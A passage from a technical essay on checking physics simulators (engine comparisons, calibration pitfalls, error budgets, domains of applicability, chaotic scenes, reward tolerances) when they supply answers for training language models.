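No step length removes this error. As the step shrinks, the simulator converges on 4.905 m with the expected order of 1 and an index of 0.12%, about 1/150 of the actual error. The rest is model-form error, which would be left even if the program solved its equations exactly, because the equations are incomplete or wrong. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, list it separately from numerical uncertainty but note that the literature often combines the two because they are hard to separate in practice. They are unusually easy to separate for the ball because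 its exact solution without air is known.

For an exam question that neglects air resistance, 4.905 m is correct. But if the question is about a real ball, a reward checker built on this simulator would reject the measured distance and reward 4.905 m instead.

### Calibration and validation

Adjusting the simulator until it agrees with a measurement can hide an error in its physics. Setting $g$ to 8.28 m/s² makes the airless simulator predict 4.14 m after one second, exactly matching the measurement. After half a second, however, it predicts 1.04 m when the real ball has fallen 1.17 m, which is 11% low, and after two seconds it is 35% high. The change to $g$ compensates for the missing air resistance only at one second, so a check at that time alone would miss the error.

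Validation has to use measurements that played no part in calibration, preferably taken under different conditions. Jakeman and colleagues require independent data and recommend calibrating with Bayesian methods, which return a range of plausible values for each constant instead of one best fit. A wide range suggests that the measurements can't determine the constant precisely.

A validation run must also be able to fail. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) describes a sound design for robots. The researchers replayed a real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and let objects slip or fall. They ruled out attaching an object to the gripper or overwriting its position with the recorded one during the run, because either shortcut would make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

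### How engines compare with each other

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on four simulated systems: a robot hand gripping an object, a falling humanoid, a swinging chain and a pile of capsules. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 ms to produce a reference path, then used longer steps, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the engine deviated from its own reference over short stretches. MuJoCo was the most consistent by orders of magnitude on the robotics-type systems. It was also the fastest on those systems, but the slowest on the capsules.

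Erez and colleagues, who disclose that they developed MuJoCo, explicitly left modelling errors out of their comparison. Their measure is therefore a form of solution verification, and an engine that doesn't model air could get a perfect score.

Kang and Hwangbo's *SimBenchmark* used exact solutions for the simple cases, such as a single sliding or bouncing body. Their own rival engine, RaiSim, came out best or near the top in most tests. Bullet did better at sliding, and MuJoCo did better at conserving a robot's energy when it used a more accurate integrator. They left MuJoCo out of the bouncing tests because its soft contacts gave no control over how elastic a collision was. That may be why Prabhudesai and colleagues had to add their own collisions with adjustable bounce when they built Sim2Reason on MuJoCo. Both comparisons favour the developers' own engine, which needn't mean bias, since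 developers naturally test the things they designed for. Two independent comparisons, cited by Collins and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, found no engine that was best at everything. One rated Bullet best overall, and the other found that the best engine changed with the task and the conditions.

The reasons lie in how engines treat contact. Le Lidec and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, rebuilt the main methods in one program and checked them against three laws:

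- The Signorini condition allows a contact force only while two bodies touch, and never lets them overlap.
- Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the bodies together.
- The maximum dissipation principle makes friction oppose sliding as strongly as that limit allows.

Solving all three at once is hard, so engines relax one or more of them. MuJoCo relaxes the Signorini condition, so a sliding body floats above the surface by $h\,\mu\,v$, where $h$ is the time step, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $v$ the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 0.8 mm. This error shrinks with the time step, so a refinement test would reveal it.

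MuJoCo also makes every contact soft so that its equations are easier to solve, a choice that Le Lidec and colleagues say has "no physical justification". *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that a resting body then sinks into the surface by an amount that is proportional to its load and depends on the user's settings. This error is the opposite of the one for sliding bodies, which float, and a smaller time step doesn't fix it. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a test in which MuJoCo matched the new method while a block stuck to the ground. After an oblique impact, however, MuJoCo's block repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy that had no physical source. The mechanism is real, but one scene chosen by a competitor is weak evidence of how often this happens.

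For idealised questions, these contact errors count as verification failures, because the question specifies rigid bodies and Coulomb friction and the code solves a slightly different problem. The errors are probably small in a typical exam problem. A builder can measure them directly by simulating blocks sliding down slopes, where the exact answer is known.

### How engines compare with measurements

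Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started three engines from the measured state of each toss and searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that gave the smallest average error. The best results were:

| Engine | Fitted friction (measured: 0.18) | Position error, % of cube width | Rotation error |
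|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7° |

MuJoCo's average position error was about 2.5 cm. Its contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, and no single setting fixed this for all the tosses. Reducing the time step below about 0.7 ms didn't improve any engine's predictions, so the remaining error was mostly model-form error. Every engine simulated the same cube and table, but the best-fitting friction values ranged from about half the measured value to twice it. The fitted friction was evidently compensating for other errors, much as the altered $g$ did for the ball.

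Acosta and colleagues fitted the constants to the same tosses they used to compute the errors, so the errors in the table measure how well calibration worked. With three constants and 550 tosses, I doubt the errors would have been much larger on new tosses of the same cube, but they might have been with a different material. They also compared Drake and MuJoCo on 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around landing. There MuJoCo had the lower error, 30 against 38 on a weighted scale, but the engines used slightly different models of the robot, which makes the comparison less clear. Their overall conclusion was favourable because all the engines captured most of the motion, though they generally failed to reproduce the bounce.

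In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured friction, bounciness and stiffness in separate experiments and entered the values into three engines without any fitting. One of the engines, Newton, uses MuJoCo's solver for rigid bodies. They left the other settings at their defaults and compared the output with motion-capture recordings of 20 real trials per task. They divided each engine's error by the typical distance between one real trial and the average trial, so a score of 1 means the simulation is about as far from the average as a typical real trial is.

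Isaac Sim and Genesis did well on a cube sliding down a slope, scoring 0.61 and 0.58 (lower is better), while the Newton engine scored 1.95. On a cube riding a turntable, Isaac Sim scored 0.17 and Newton scored 20. All the engines did badly on a bouncing ball, where the best score was 15.6. None reproduced a Newton's cradle, the row of hanging steel balls in which the last one flies out when the first one hits. Only two engines ran it, and they passed on about a fifth and a quarter of the momentum that the real cradle did. Results for cloth and foam were mostly worse than for sliding blocks, and no engine was best on every test.

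Even the pendulum had a period about 10% too long in Isaac Sim and Newton. Part of that gap may come from the measurement, because Wang and colleagues list the real period as 1.14 s in one place and 1.06 s in another. They also ran all the rigid-body tasks at a single time step of about 5.6 ms, so their scores mix numerical error with model-form error. Separating the two would require repeating the runs with smaller steps.

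These numbers are less alarming for someone writing exam questions than they look. Unlike pulleys, springs and steadily sliding blocks, cradles and bouncing balls involve brief, violent contacts. In a training set meant for predicting measurements, collisions need the most checking.

### What the standards require

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes separate verification and validation standards for different fields, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 for medical devices. They broadly follow the steps described above. V&V 40 ties the amount of evidence to the risk of the decision the simulation will support. *Stage 6*, a guide from CMAC, a British research centre for pharmaceutical manufacturing, summarises the process as setting a plan in advance and then reviewing the verification, validation and uncertainty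 evidence against it. An ASME subcommittee is working on equivalent standards for machine learning.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its 43 requirements cover what teams must do and report, but leave the methods to each discipline. Teams first judge how critical a simulation is, based on how much it influences a decision and the consequences of that decision. They then assess the simulator, including its verification, its validation and where its data came from. They assess each set of results separately, including how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, grades run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, a 4 means that all outputs compare well with the real system across its full operation. NASA's revised handbook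 (2025) added guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

The 2024 revision also requires teams to record units and coordinate frames and to track known defects. In the PhysX case, version 5.3.1 had the faulty threshold and 5.4.0 has the corrected one, so a builder who stores the engine version with every training question can later find and replace those generated with the faulty version.

Jakeman and colleagues' 16 recommendations are for models that learn to imitate or speed up a simulator. These models need extra checks because a neural network usually has no theoretical order of convergence to test against. They therefore advise retraining the network with different data samples and random starting points, and reporting how much the error varies. Much of their other advice, such as documenting the data and comparing the model with alternatives, would suit a question generator just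 as well.

### Whether anyone can validate a model

In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that it is true or sound. Natural systems are open, meaning that some inputs are always unknown. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of rock that nobody has drilled. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel. Arguing that a model is right because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their view, agreement with data can support a model to varying degrees but never prove it true.

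The altered $g$ is a small example of their concern, since a model with the wrong physics matched the only available measurement perfectly. The usual reply accepts their argument and drops the claim that validation shows a model is true. Jakeman and colleagues write that validation determines whether a model is "acceptable for its specific purpose rather than universally ...", and they concede that the people with a stake in the result must judge what is acceptable.

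That reply seems right to me, but it relies heavily on the statement of purpose. An engineer who reads that a simulator is good only for short falls of heavy objects can avoid using it for anything else. A language model trained on the simulator's answers will get questions from people who have never seen that statement. The difficulty hardly arises for idealised problems, such as a block on a frictionless wedge, because the answer follows entirely from the stated assumptions. But this holds only if each question states them, so "neglect air resistance" should appear in every training question that needs it.

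## Estimating the error and marking where the simulator holds

A simulator that has passed its checks is still more accurate on some questions than on others. Its answer for a ball one second into a fall may be accurate to within 0.1%, while its answer after a dozen collisions may be worthless, and a reward checker with one fixed tolerance applies the same tolerance to both. The builder of a training set therefore needs to estimate the error in each answer and discard answers from outside the simulator's domain of applicability, the range of conditions in which the error is known to stay within a stated limit. Uncertainty quantification provides the estimate by working out how large the errors may be and where they come from.

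### An error budget for one answer

In a teaching module about a projectile, ASME (2026) divides the error into four sources: the numerical method, the inputs, the measurements that serve for comparison, and the form of the model. The falling table-tennis ball can show how the accounting works. Suppose a simulator now includes drag, and somebody checks its prediction against a real ball one second after release, when the ball has fallen about 4.14 m. Plausible sizes for everything except model-form error are:

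| Source | Assumed uncertainty | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical: time step | 1 ms step | 0.1% |
| Input: drag coefficient | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 1.6% |
| Input: air density | 1.2 ± 0.04 kg/m³ | 0.5% |
| Measurement: clock | ± 10 ms | 1.7% |

Each effect comes from changing one input and recomputing the fall. The clock matters so much because the ball is moving at 7.1 m/s by then and travels 7 cm in 10 ms. With dozens of uncertain inputs, it is easier to run the scene a few hundred times, drawing every input at random from its range each time, and look at the spread of the answers.

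If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their squares add:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{in}}^2 + u_{\text{meas}}^2} = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.4\%.$$

Simply adding the errors would give 3.9%, but that total is right only if they all push the result in the same direction. Squaring the errors also makes the largest ones dominate the total. Halving the time step here would change the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a faster clock or a measurement of the drag coefficient would be a better use of effort.

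Model-form error isn't included under the square root because it has to be inferred from the gap between simulator and measurement. The airless simulator has no uncertain drag coefficient or air density, so the uncertainty of its comparison is only about 1.7%. Its answer is 18.5% too high, about eleven times that uncertainty, and the missing physics is the obvious explanation. If the drag simulator agreed with the measurement to within 2.4%, that would be encouraging, but the simulator could still have model-form error too small for this experiment to detect.

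The square-root rule also fails for errors that many answers share. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates this with a stockpile of weapons, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the cause is a manufacturing process that spoils one weapon in ten at random, about 90% of the stockpile works. If the cause is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either all the weapons work or none do. Similarly, if 6,400 training answers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the correct ones contradict the 640 or so bad ones. But if they all depend on a friction law that has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that every answer is wrong. A builder should therefore record which law or constant each uncertainty comes from, as well as its size.

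### Adding a term for the missing physics

Engineers who have measurements can estimate the model-form error along with everything else. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), wrote each observation as

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement made under conditions $x_i$ (for the ball, the time of the fall), and $\eta$ is the simulator's output given those conditions and constants $\theta$ such as $g$. The factor $\rho$, which many later users leave out, rescales the output, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the part of reality that the simulator would miss even with the best constants. Since nobody knows its shape, the usual method treats it as a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values at nearby conditions tend to be similar, and uses the measurements to narrow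 it down.

The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the 2012 report, applies the idea to balls dropped from a tower. The simulator includes only gravity, and it predicts the drop time well for a bowling ball but badly for a basketball and a baseball. The chapter therefore adds a correction to the drop time that is proportional to the height and depends on the ball's radius and density. The corrected predictions fit the tested balls much better, but a correction learned from data is reliable only near those data. This one is linear and doesn't account for terminal speed, so its predictions become suspect for longer drops. The committee also warns against applying it to a golf ball, which is smaller than any of the balls tested.

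### Confident answers to reverse questions

Leaving out $\delta$ does more damage when the aim is to infer a constant. In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator computes work as $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The true $\beta$ is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction and produces $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports fits of $\beta$ to measurements at efforts between 2 and 6. With 11 measurements, the estimate was 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.023. With 91, it was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The extra data reduced the uncertainty but not the error, leaving the estimate about 17 standard deviations below the true value.

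The same thing happens to a reverse question about a real ball. Suppose a table-tennis ball falls 4.14 m from rest in one second, and the question asks for the acceleration due to gravity. The airless simulator gives 8.28 m/s², the compensating value from the calibration example. With the 10 ms clock, the uncertainty is about 0.14 m/s². Repeating the drop a hundred times would shrink the uncertainty to 0.014 m/s², but the estimate would still be centred on 8.28. A reward checker using this answer with a 5% tolerance would reward anything from 7.87 to 8.69 m/s² and reject the correct 9.81.

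The error comes from combining a measured outcome with an idealised simulator, which can happen when someone adds laboratory data to make the questions more realistic. If the builder takes the outcome from the simulator too, and writes "neglecting air resistance, the ball falls 4.905 m", the answer is 9.81 again and the question is sound. Sim2Reason's reverse questions do this, so they avoid the error.

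When a fitted constant changes with the conditions, the simulator's equations may be missing something. The airless simulator needs a $g$ of 9.34 m/s² to match the ball's fall after half a second, 8.28 after one second and 6.12 after two. Gravity doesn't weaken as a ball falls, so the error must be in the equations. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, similarly recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences that remain after the best fit form a smooth pattern across the conditions.

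Adding the discrepancy term only partly solves the problem. In O'Hagan's example, it made the range of plausible values for $\beta$ much wider and stopped extra data from making the overconfidence worse, but the range still missed the true value of 0.65. This happens because the data can't separate $\theta$ from the discrepancy. For any $\theta$, however implausible, setting $\delta(x) = r(x) - \eta(x,\theta)$ makes the sum $\eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x)$ exactly match the real system's behaviour, $r(x)$. Unlimited measurements would determine $r$ within the measured range but still not determine $\theta$.

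What settles the matter is knowledge about the discrepancy from outside the data. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reads the 2014 result strictly, as showing that knowing the form of the discrepancy in advance is the only way to reduce the bias. O'Hagan's own advice is milder. For the machine, he suggests requiring $\delta$ to be zero at zero effort and increasingly negative after that, as friction would make it. The ball shows how much such knowledge is worth. Drag that grows with the square of the speed shortens a brief fall by an amount that grows as $t^4$, so

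$$y(t) \approx \tfrac12 g t^2 - c\,t^4.$$

The measured falls of 1.168 m at half a second and 4.140 m at one second give two equations in two unknowns, which yield $g = 9.70$ m/s². This estimate is 1% low instead of 16% low, and it doesn't require knowing the drag coefficient.

Not all researchers accept that the form of the discrepancy function should come from physics. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) holds that the best one would be "form free", with no constraints set on its shape beforehand. This is sensible for predicting within the range of the data, where flexibility helps the fit, but it looks like the wrong choice for finding a constant, because flexibility makes the constant impossible to determine. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) notes that a general-purpose correction can also break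 physical laws that the simulator obeyed.

Modeling a simulator's error with a discrepancy term sometimes works. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) generated data from a simple model of blood pressure and flow, then fitted a version of the model with one resistance missing. Without a discrepancy term, the true value of one constant lay in the far tail of the estimate every time, and the fit treated the mismatch as measurement noise. With the term, the estimates covered the true values. The physics built into the method may explain the better result, but the test data also came from a model closely related to the fitted one, and real blood vessels differ from it more.

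A question generator should avoid reverse questions about real systems unless someone has measured the constant independently. Forward questions are safer because a fitted simulator can make good predictions within the range of its data even if its constants are wrong.

### Drawing the domain

The National Academies committee concluded that a bare declaration that a model is "validated" can't be justified. The declaration has to name the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions. For the falling ball, one can work out all three. Dividing the airless distance by the true one, and keeping the leading term, gives

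$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{g t}{v_t}\right)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the terminal speed, about 8.8 m/s. The error reaches 5% after about half a second, when the ball has fallen 1.17 m. A drag coefficient of 0.4 or 0.5 instead of 0.45 would move the limit to 0.53 or 0.48 s. There is a lower limit too, because with a 1 ms step the numerical error is 5% at 20 ms. For questions about how far a real table-tennis ball has fallen, the airless simulator's domain at 5% accuracy is therefore a window from about 20 ms to just under half a second.

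The window applies only to that quantity. For a question about the ball's speed, the error grows twice as fast, as $\tfrac13 (gt/v_t)^2$, and the window ends after only 0.35 s. The National Research Council notes more generally that a model can be excellent for one output and poor for another in the same run, so nobody can assign the model a single accuracy.

The formula also shows how the domain changes with the ball. A steel ball of the same size has a terminal speed of roughly 87 m/s, so the airless answer stays within 5% for about five seconds, or more than 100 m of falling. Mass, diameter, air density, drag coefficient, gravity and time affect the error only through $gt/v_t$, which has to stay below about 0.56 to keep the error within 5%. Reducing many parameters to one number like this makes a domain far easier to map, since a scene with ten independent parameters would need 59,049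 checks to cover every combination of a low, a middle and a high value.

Few generators have a formula like this for every scene, so the domain usually has to be inferred from scattered measurements, and opinions differ about how far beyond them it extends. In the tower example, researchers drop a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 m, and want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 m. A cautious domain includes only those three balls and those heights. A liberal one includes any ball whose radius and density lie inside the triangle that the three balls form on a graph. The softball is inside that triangle, but its surface may be rougher or smoother than theirs, and the model has no input for roughness. The committee says that how to widen the uncertainty in such cases is an open question.

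Scenes with many parameters make the difficulty worse. According to the National Research Council, virtually any new problem in a high-dimensional space lies outside the region that a finite set of measurements encloses. A generator that joins random pulleys, springs and wedges produces such problems. Jakeman and colleagues similarly conclude that error in a model's structure remains hard to quantify because experiments rarely cover all the conditions of use. It is realistic to check each type of component separately and then a sample of combinations, but this can't rule out a fault that appears only when, say, a scene includes both a rope and a collision.

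For idealised exam questions, the domain is much wider, because the questions leave out air too. Its limits are numerical and exclude very short times, very fast impacts, triangles that the distance routine can't handle, and chaotic scenes.

### Chaotic scenes

In a chaotic scene, two runs that start almost identically end up completely different. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is the textbook case. While the difference between two runs is still small, it grows on average as

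$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error and $\lambda$ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. Setting the error to the largest acceptable value and solving for time gives the horizon beyond which an answer is useless. With a growth rate of 5 per second, which is a reasonable order of magnitude for a tabletop double pendulum, a starting error of one part in a million reaches 5% after

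$$t = \frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{0.05}{10^{-6}} \approx 2.2\ \text{s}.$$

A builder should discard any answer past the horizon. Better precision hardly helps, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Making the initial state a thousand times more accurate extends the horizon by 1.4 seconds. Rounding in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, at about one part in $10^{16}$, would by itself spoil the answer after 6.8 seconds. The error of the time-stepping method is far larger, and if it is 0.1%, the horizon is 0.8 seconds.

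Rounding in the question text can also introduce a starting error. Suppose the generator simulates a mass of 1.23456 kg but prints 1.23 kg. In this scene, the 0.37% difference would grow to 5% in about half a second, and someone who solved the printed problem perfectly would then fail the check. Rounding the parameters before the simulation prevents this.

The builder can find the growth rate with one extra run, by shifting the starting position by one part in a million and comparing the two recordings. If the difference has grown about 150-fold after a second, the rate is about 5 per second. The test also detects scenes that aren't strictly chaotic but where a tiny change can alter the outcome, such as a ball that either clips a peg or just misses it. The filter that Prabhudesai and colleagues use to cut Sim2Reason's recordings wouldn't reliably reveal this sensitivity, because it responds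 to spikes in acceleration, and a double pendulum can swing smoothly while its error grows.

Some questions about chaotic scenes remain usable past the horizon. The total energy of a frictionless double pendulum stays constant, and a good solver will compute it accurately long after its angles have become inaccurate. Averages over long runs are often stable too. So the builder can keep the scene and discard only the questions about exact positions and speeds past the horizon.

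### Choosing the tolerance

The reward tolerance has to do two jobs that pull against each other. It must be wide enough that a right answer passes in spite of the simulator's error, and narrow enough that wrong reasoning fails. Let $U$ be a cautious bound on the error of the recorded answer, and let $G$ be the gap between the right answer and the likeliest wrong one, both as fractions of the recorded answer. The right answer may lie up to $U$ away from the recorded value. The wrong answer may lie as close as $G - U$. The tolerance $\tau$ must therefore satisfy

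$$U \le \tau < G - U,$$

which is possible only if $G$ is more than twice $U$. If it isn't, the question can't separate right from wrong and should go.

For the real ball after one second, the most likely mistake is to ignore air resistance, which gives 4.905 m instead of 4.14 m, a gap of 18.5%. A 20% tolerance would accept both answers. If $U$ is twice the 2.4% standard deviation worked out earlier, or about 5%, any tolerance between 5% and 13% works. The 5% that Sim2Reason uses is at the bottom of that range.

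For idealised questions, the same 5% tolerance is far too loose, because the numerical error in a smooth scene is at most a few tenths of a percent. A 2% tolerance would reject the glued-wedge answer of 23 newtons, which passes at 5%, and still leave plenty of room for rounding. Setting each question's tolerance at a few times its own uncertainty would save many problems that a fixed tolerance either spoils or forces the filter to discard.

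Very tight tolerances can reject correct physics because people round. A student who takes $g$ as 10 m/s² gets a one-second fall of 5 m, which is 1.9% too far, so a 1% tolerance would mark the answer wrong unless the question states the value of $g$. A relative tolerance also fails when the true value is near zero. A block on a spring stops for an instant at each end of its swing, and 5% of its speed there is too small a margin for even a sound calculation to meet. Questions about such moments need an absolute tolerance as well, for instance 1% of the block's top speed.

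With a 5% tolerance, the airless simulator gives acceptable answers about the real ball up to half a second. Within that domain, a model earns the reward whether or not it accounts for air, so training on those questions teaches it nothing about drag. Training on questions about later times would teach it that drag doesn't exist. Staying inside the domain keeps false physics out of the training set, but only a better simulator or real measurements can add the missing physics.

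Supervised fine-tuning doesn't grade answers within a tolerance, but the builder can print only the digits that the uncertainty supports, such as "4.1 m" instead of "4.1396 m". A generator should also sample its parameters inside the domain where the simulator holds, because discarding bad questions afterwards removes collisions and chaos and leaves mostly heavy, slow and simple scenes. A model trained on those may expect every scene to have a computable answer. Keeping a few chaotic scenes, with "the position can't be predicted this far ahead" as the rewarded answer, would be an easy correction.

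### Domains for learned models

Some generators take their answers from a neural network that imitates a simulator or fits experiments, like the network behind some of rbio1's rewards. Wu and colleagues list different sources of error for such models: noise in the training data, gaps in its coverage, predictions beyond its range, an unsuitable network design, and the randomness of training. They add that these usually can't be separated, so one can only estimate the total. These networks have no neglected term, like drag, from which to derive the limits of their domain, so those limits have to come from the data.

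The simplest idea is that a model is reliable near the examples it learned from. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, made this precise for models that predict the properties of materials. Each material is a list of numbers, its features, and so a point in space. They place a small bump of probability on every training point and add the bumps to get a density. The dissimilarity of a new material $x$ is

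$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any training point}},$$

so $d$ is 0 in the thick of the training data and 1 where there is none. A material counts as inside the domain if $d$ is below a cutoff. Density has an advantage over drawing an outline round the data: if the training points form a ring, the outline includes the empty middle, where the model has learned nothing.

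Testing the cutoff requires a definition of "inside", and there is no single correct one. Schultz and colleagues tried four. A material is inside if (1) it is chemically similar to the training materials, (2) the model's error on it is smaller than the error from always guessing the average, (3) the model's error on a group of similar cases is smaller than the error from always guessing the average, or (4) the model's estimates of its own error are reliable for such a group. The last definition suits a question generator well, because a network that is sometimes wrong can still supply training answers if its error estimates are reliable, since the builder will know which answers to drop.

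They tested the method on five data sets. For each definition that involves predictions, they used four types of model, giving 20 combinations. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of accepted cases that are truly inside the domain with the share of inside cases that the method accepts, and has a maximum of 1. For chemical similarity, the scores ran from 0.71 to 1.00. For errors on single materials, 18 of the 20 combinations scored above 0.7, and for errors on groups, 16 scored 1. For the reliability of the error estimates, only 11 scored above 0.7, and two did no better than a naive guess.

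The scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. In seven of the 20 single-material tests, the cutoff with the best F1 accepted nearly every case. If 62% of cases belong inside, accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.77. The perfect scores for groups are partly a result of the grouping, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose each cutoff to fit the groups that it then sorted. Even so, errors generally rose with $d$, and a builder can choose a stricter cutoff to accept fewer cases and make fewer mistakes. Distance from the training data seems to be a good warning of large errors but a weaker guide to when a model's error estimates can be trusted.

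All of this assumes that each case is a short list of meaningful numbers. Schultz and colleagues intend the method for data in tables, warn that it can fail when there are very many features, and note that even the distance between two points can be measured in more than one way. Questions in words have all these problems. "Neglect air resistance" and "do not neglect air resistance" differ by two words, yet the right answers to the ball question differ by 18.5%. A table-tennis ball and a skydiver under an open parachute obey the same drag equation, though their descriptions may share almost no words. One could measure distance between the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that language models make from text, but in so many dimensions almost every new question lies far from all the others, and nearness would partly reflect wording and topic instead of physics.

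A question generator has the scene file, so it can compute $gt/v_t$ or any other controlling number and check whether the simulator is valid there before writing the question. A user of the trained model supplies only text, so any check at that stage has to work out the physics from the text first.

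## When the trained model copies the simulator's errors

A model trained on a simulator's answers learns any error left in them. Liu and David describe this as the gap between simulation and reality propagating into the AI model. A little algebra shows how much of the error the model learns and why a larger training set doesn't remove it.

### Why more data leaves the bias

Suppose the right answer to a question is $f$ and the simulator's answer is $f + b$. The bias $b$ is an error that every run repeats (it is the discrepancy term from engineering calibration with its sign reversed). The training examples also contain random scatter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A learner that minimises squared error settles on the average of its $n$ examples, so its expected squared error is

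$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - f)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With a bias of 2% and a scatter of 10%, the typical error is 10.2% after one example, 2.8% after 25, 2.2% after 100 and 2.0% after 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples reduces the error by about 0.2 percentage points.

In a real training set nearly every example has a different question, but the result carries over. For a question $x$ with training answer $y$, the expected squared error of a guess $g$ against the training answers is

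$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - g\big)^2.$$

No guess can change the variance, so the best guess is the average training answer, $f(x) + b(x)$. The bias can vary from question to question. After a one-second fall, an airless simulator is 18.5% off for a table-tennis ball but only 0.2% off for a steel ball of the same size, and a good enough learner will reproduce both errors. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model minimises $-\log p$ instead of squared error, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. A deterministic simulator gives one answer per question, so the model learns that answer.

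Some errors are partly bias and partly scatter. For example, an engine that registers collisions only at the end of a time step registers each one up to a full step late, and the exact delay depends on details that can't be worked out from the question. Over many scenes, the scatter averages out and the model learns the average delay of half a step.

A language model doesn't start from nothing, though. It may already know about air resistance from pretraining. As a rough picture, treat that knowledge as $m$ correct examples that the model has already seen. After $n$ biased ones, its error is

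$$b\,\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If $m$ is 1,000, then 100 biased examples transfer 9% of the bias and 10,000 transfer 91%. In this case, more simulated data makes the model worse.

### Copying a quantum calculation

Materials scientists already train neural networks on simulator data sets that can exceed 100 million calculations. Their simulator is density functional theory (DFT), which computes the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one of its terms, the exchange–correlation functional, which covers the quantum effects of electrons on one another. Nobody does, so researchers use approximations such as PBE and RPBE, each with characteristic errors. For instance, PBE tends to overestimate the spacing between atoms in a crystal by about 1%.

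DFT is also slow. It can simulate a few hundred atoms for some trillionths of a second, so researchers train networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials to do the same job faster. These networks predict the energy $E$ of an arrangement of atoms, and usually calculate the force on each atom from how the energy changes as the atom moves, $f_i = -\partial E/\partial r_i$.

The potential is trained to match DFT results, so one that learned PBE perfectly would also predict crystals about 1% too large. Errors in energy can matter more, because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier the atoms must cross. At 500 K, an error of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) in the barrier changes the predicted rate about tenfold. *How accurate are foundational machine learning interatomic potentials for heterogeneous catalysis?* (Kempen, Cheula and Andersen, 2025) therefore calls for very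 high accuracy in both the potential and the method that produced its training data.

The usual benchmarks can't reveal the copied error because, as Kempen and colleagues point out, developers typically test a potential on held-back portions of its own training data, which contain the same bias. Their test of 80 potentials used separate data sets on surfaces and catalysts, but the reference answers still came from DFT. Some of the 80 had learned from PBE calculations, some from RPBE, and others from a mixture of PBE with and without an added correction, so two potentials can disagree just because their training simulators did. Many of the potentials failed catastrophically on magnetic materials, and the failures correlated clearly with their training data.

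Further training on DFT can change which errors a potential copies. In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy*, Hänseroth, Flötotto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned potentials from five families on about 2,000 DFT snapshots of one material at a time, for seven materials. Force errors fell 5- to 15-fold, from 0.15–0.45 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) to 0.02–0.07, but these errors were measured against the same kind of calculation that supplied the snapshots. Some of those calculations used PBE and some used another approximation, BLYP. A potential tuned on BLYP copies BLYP's errors instead of those in its original training data.

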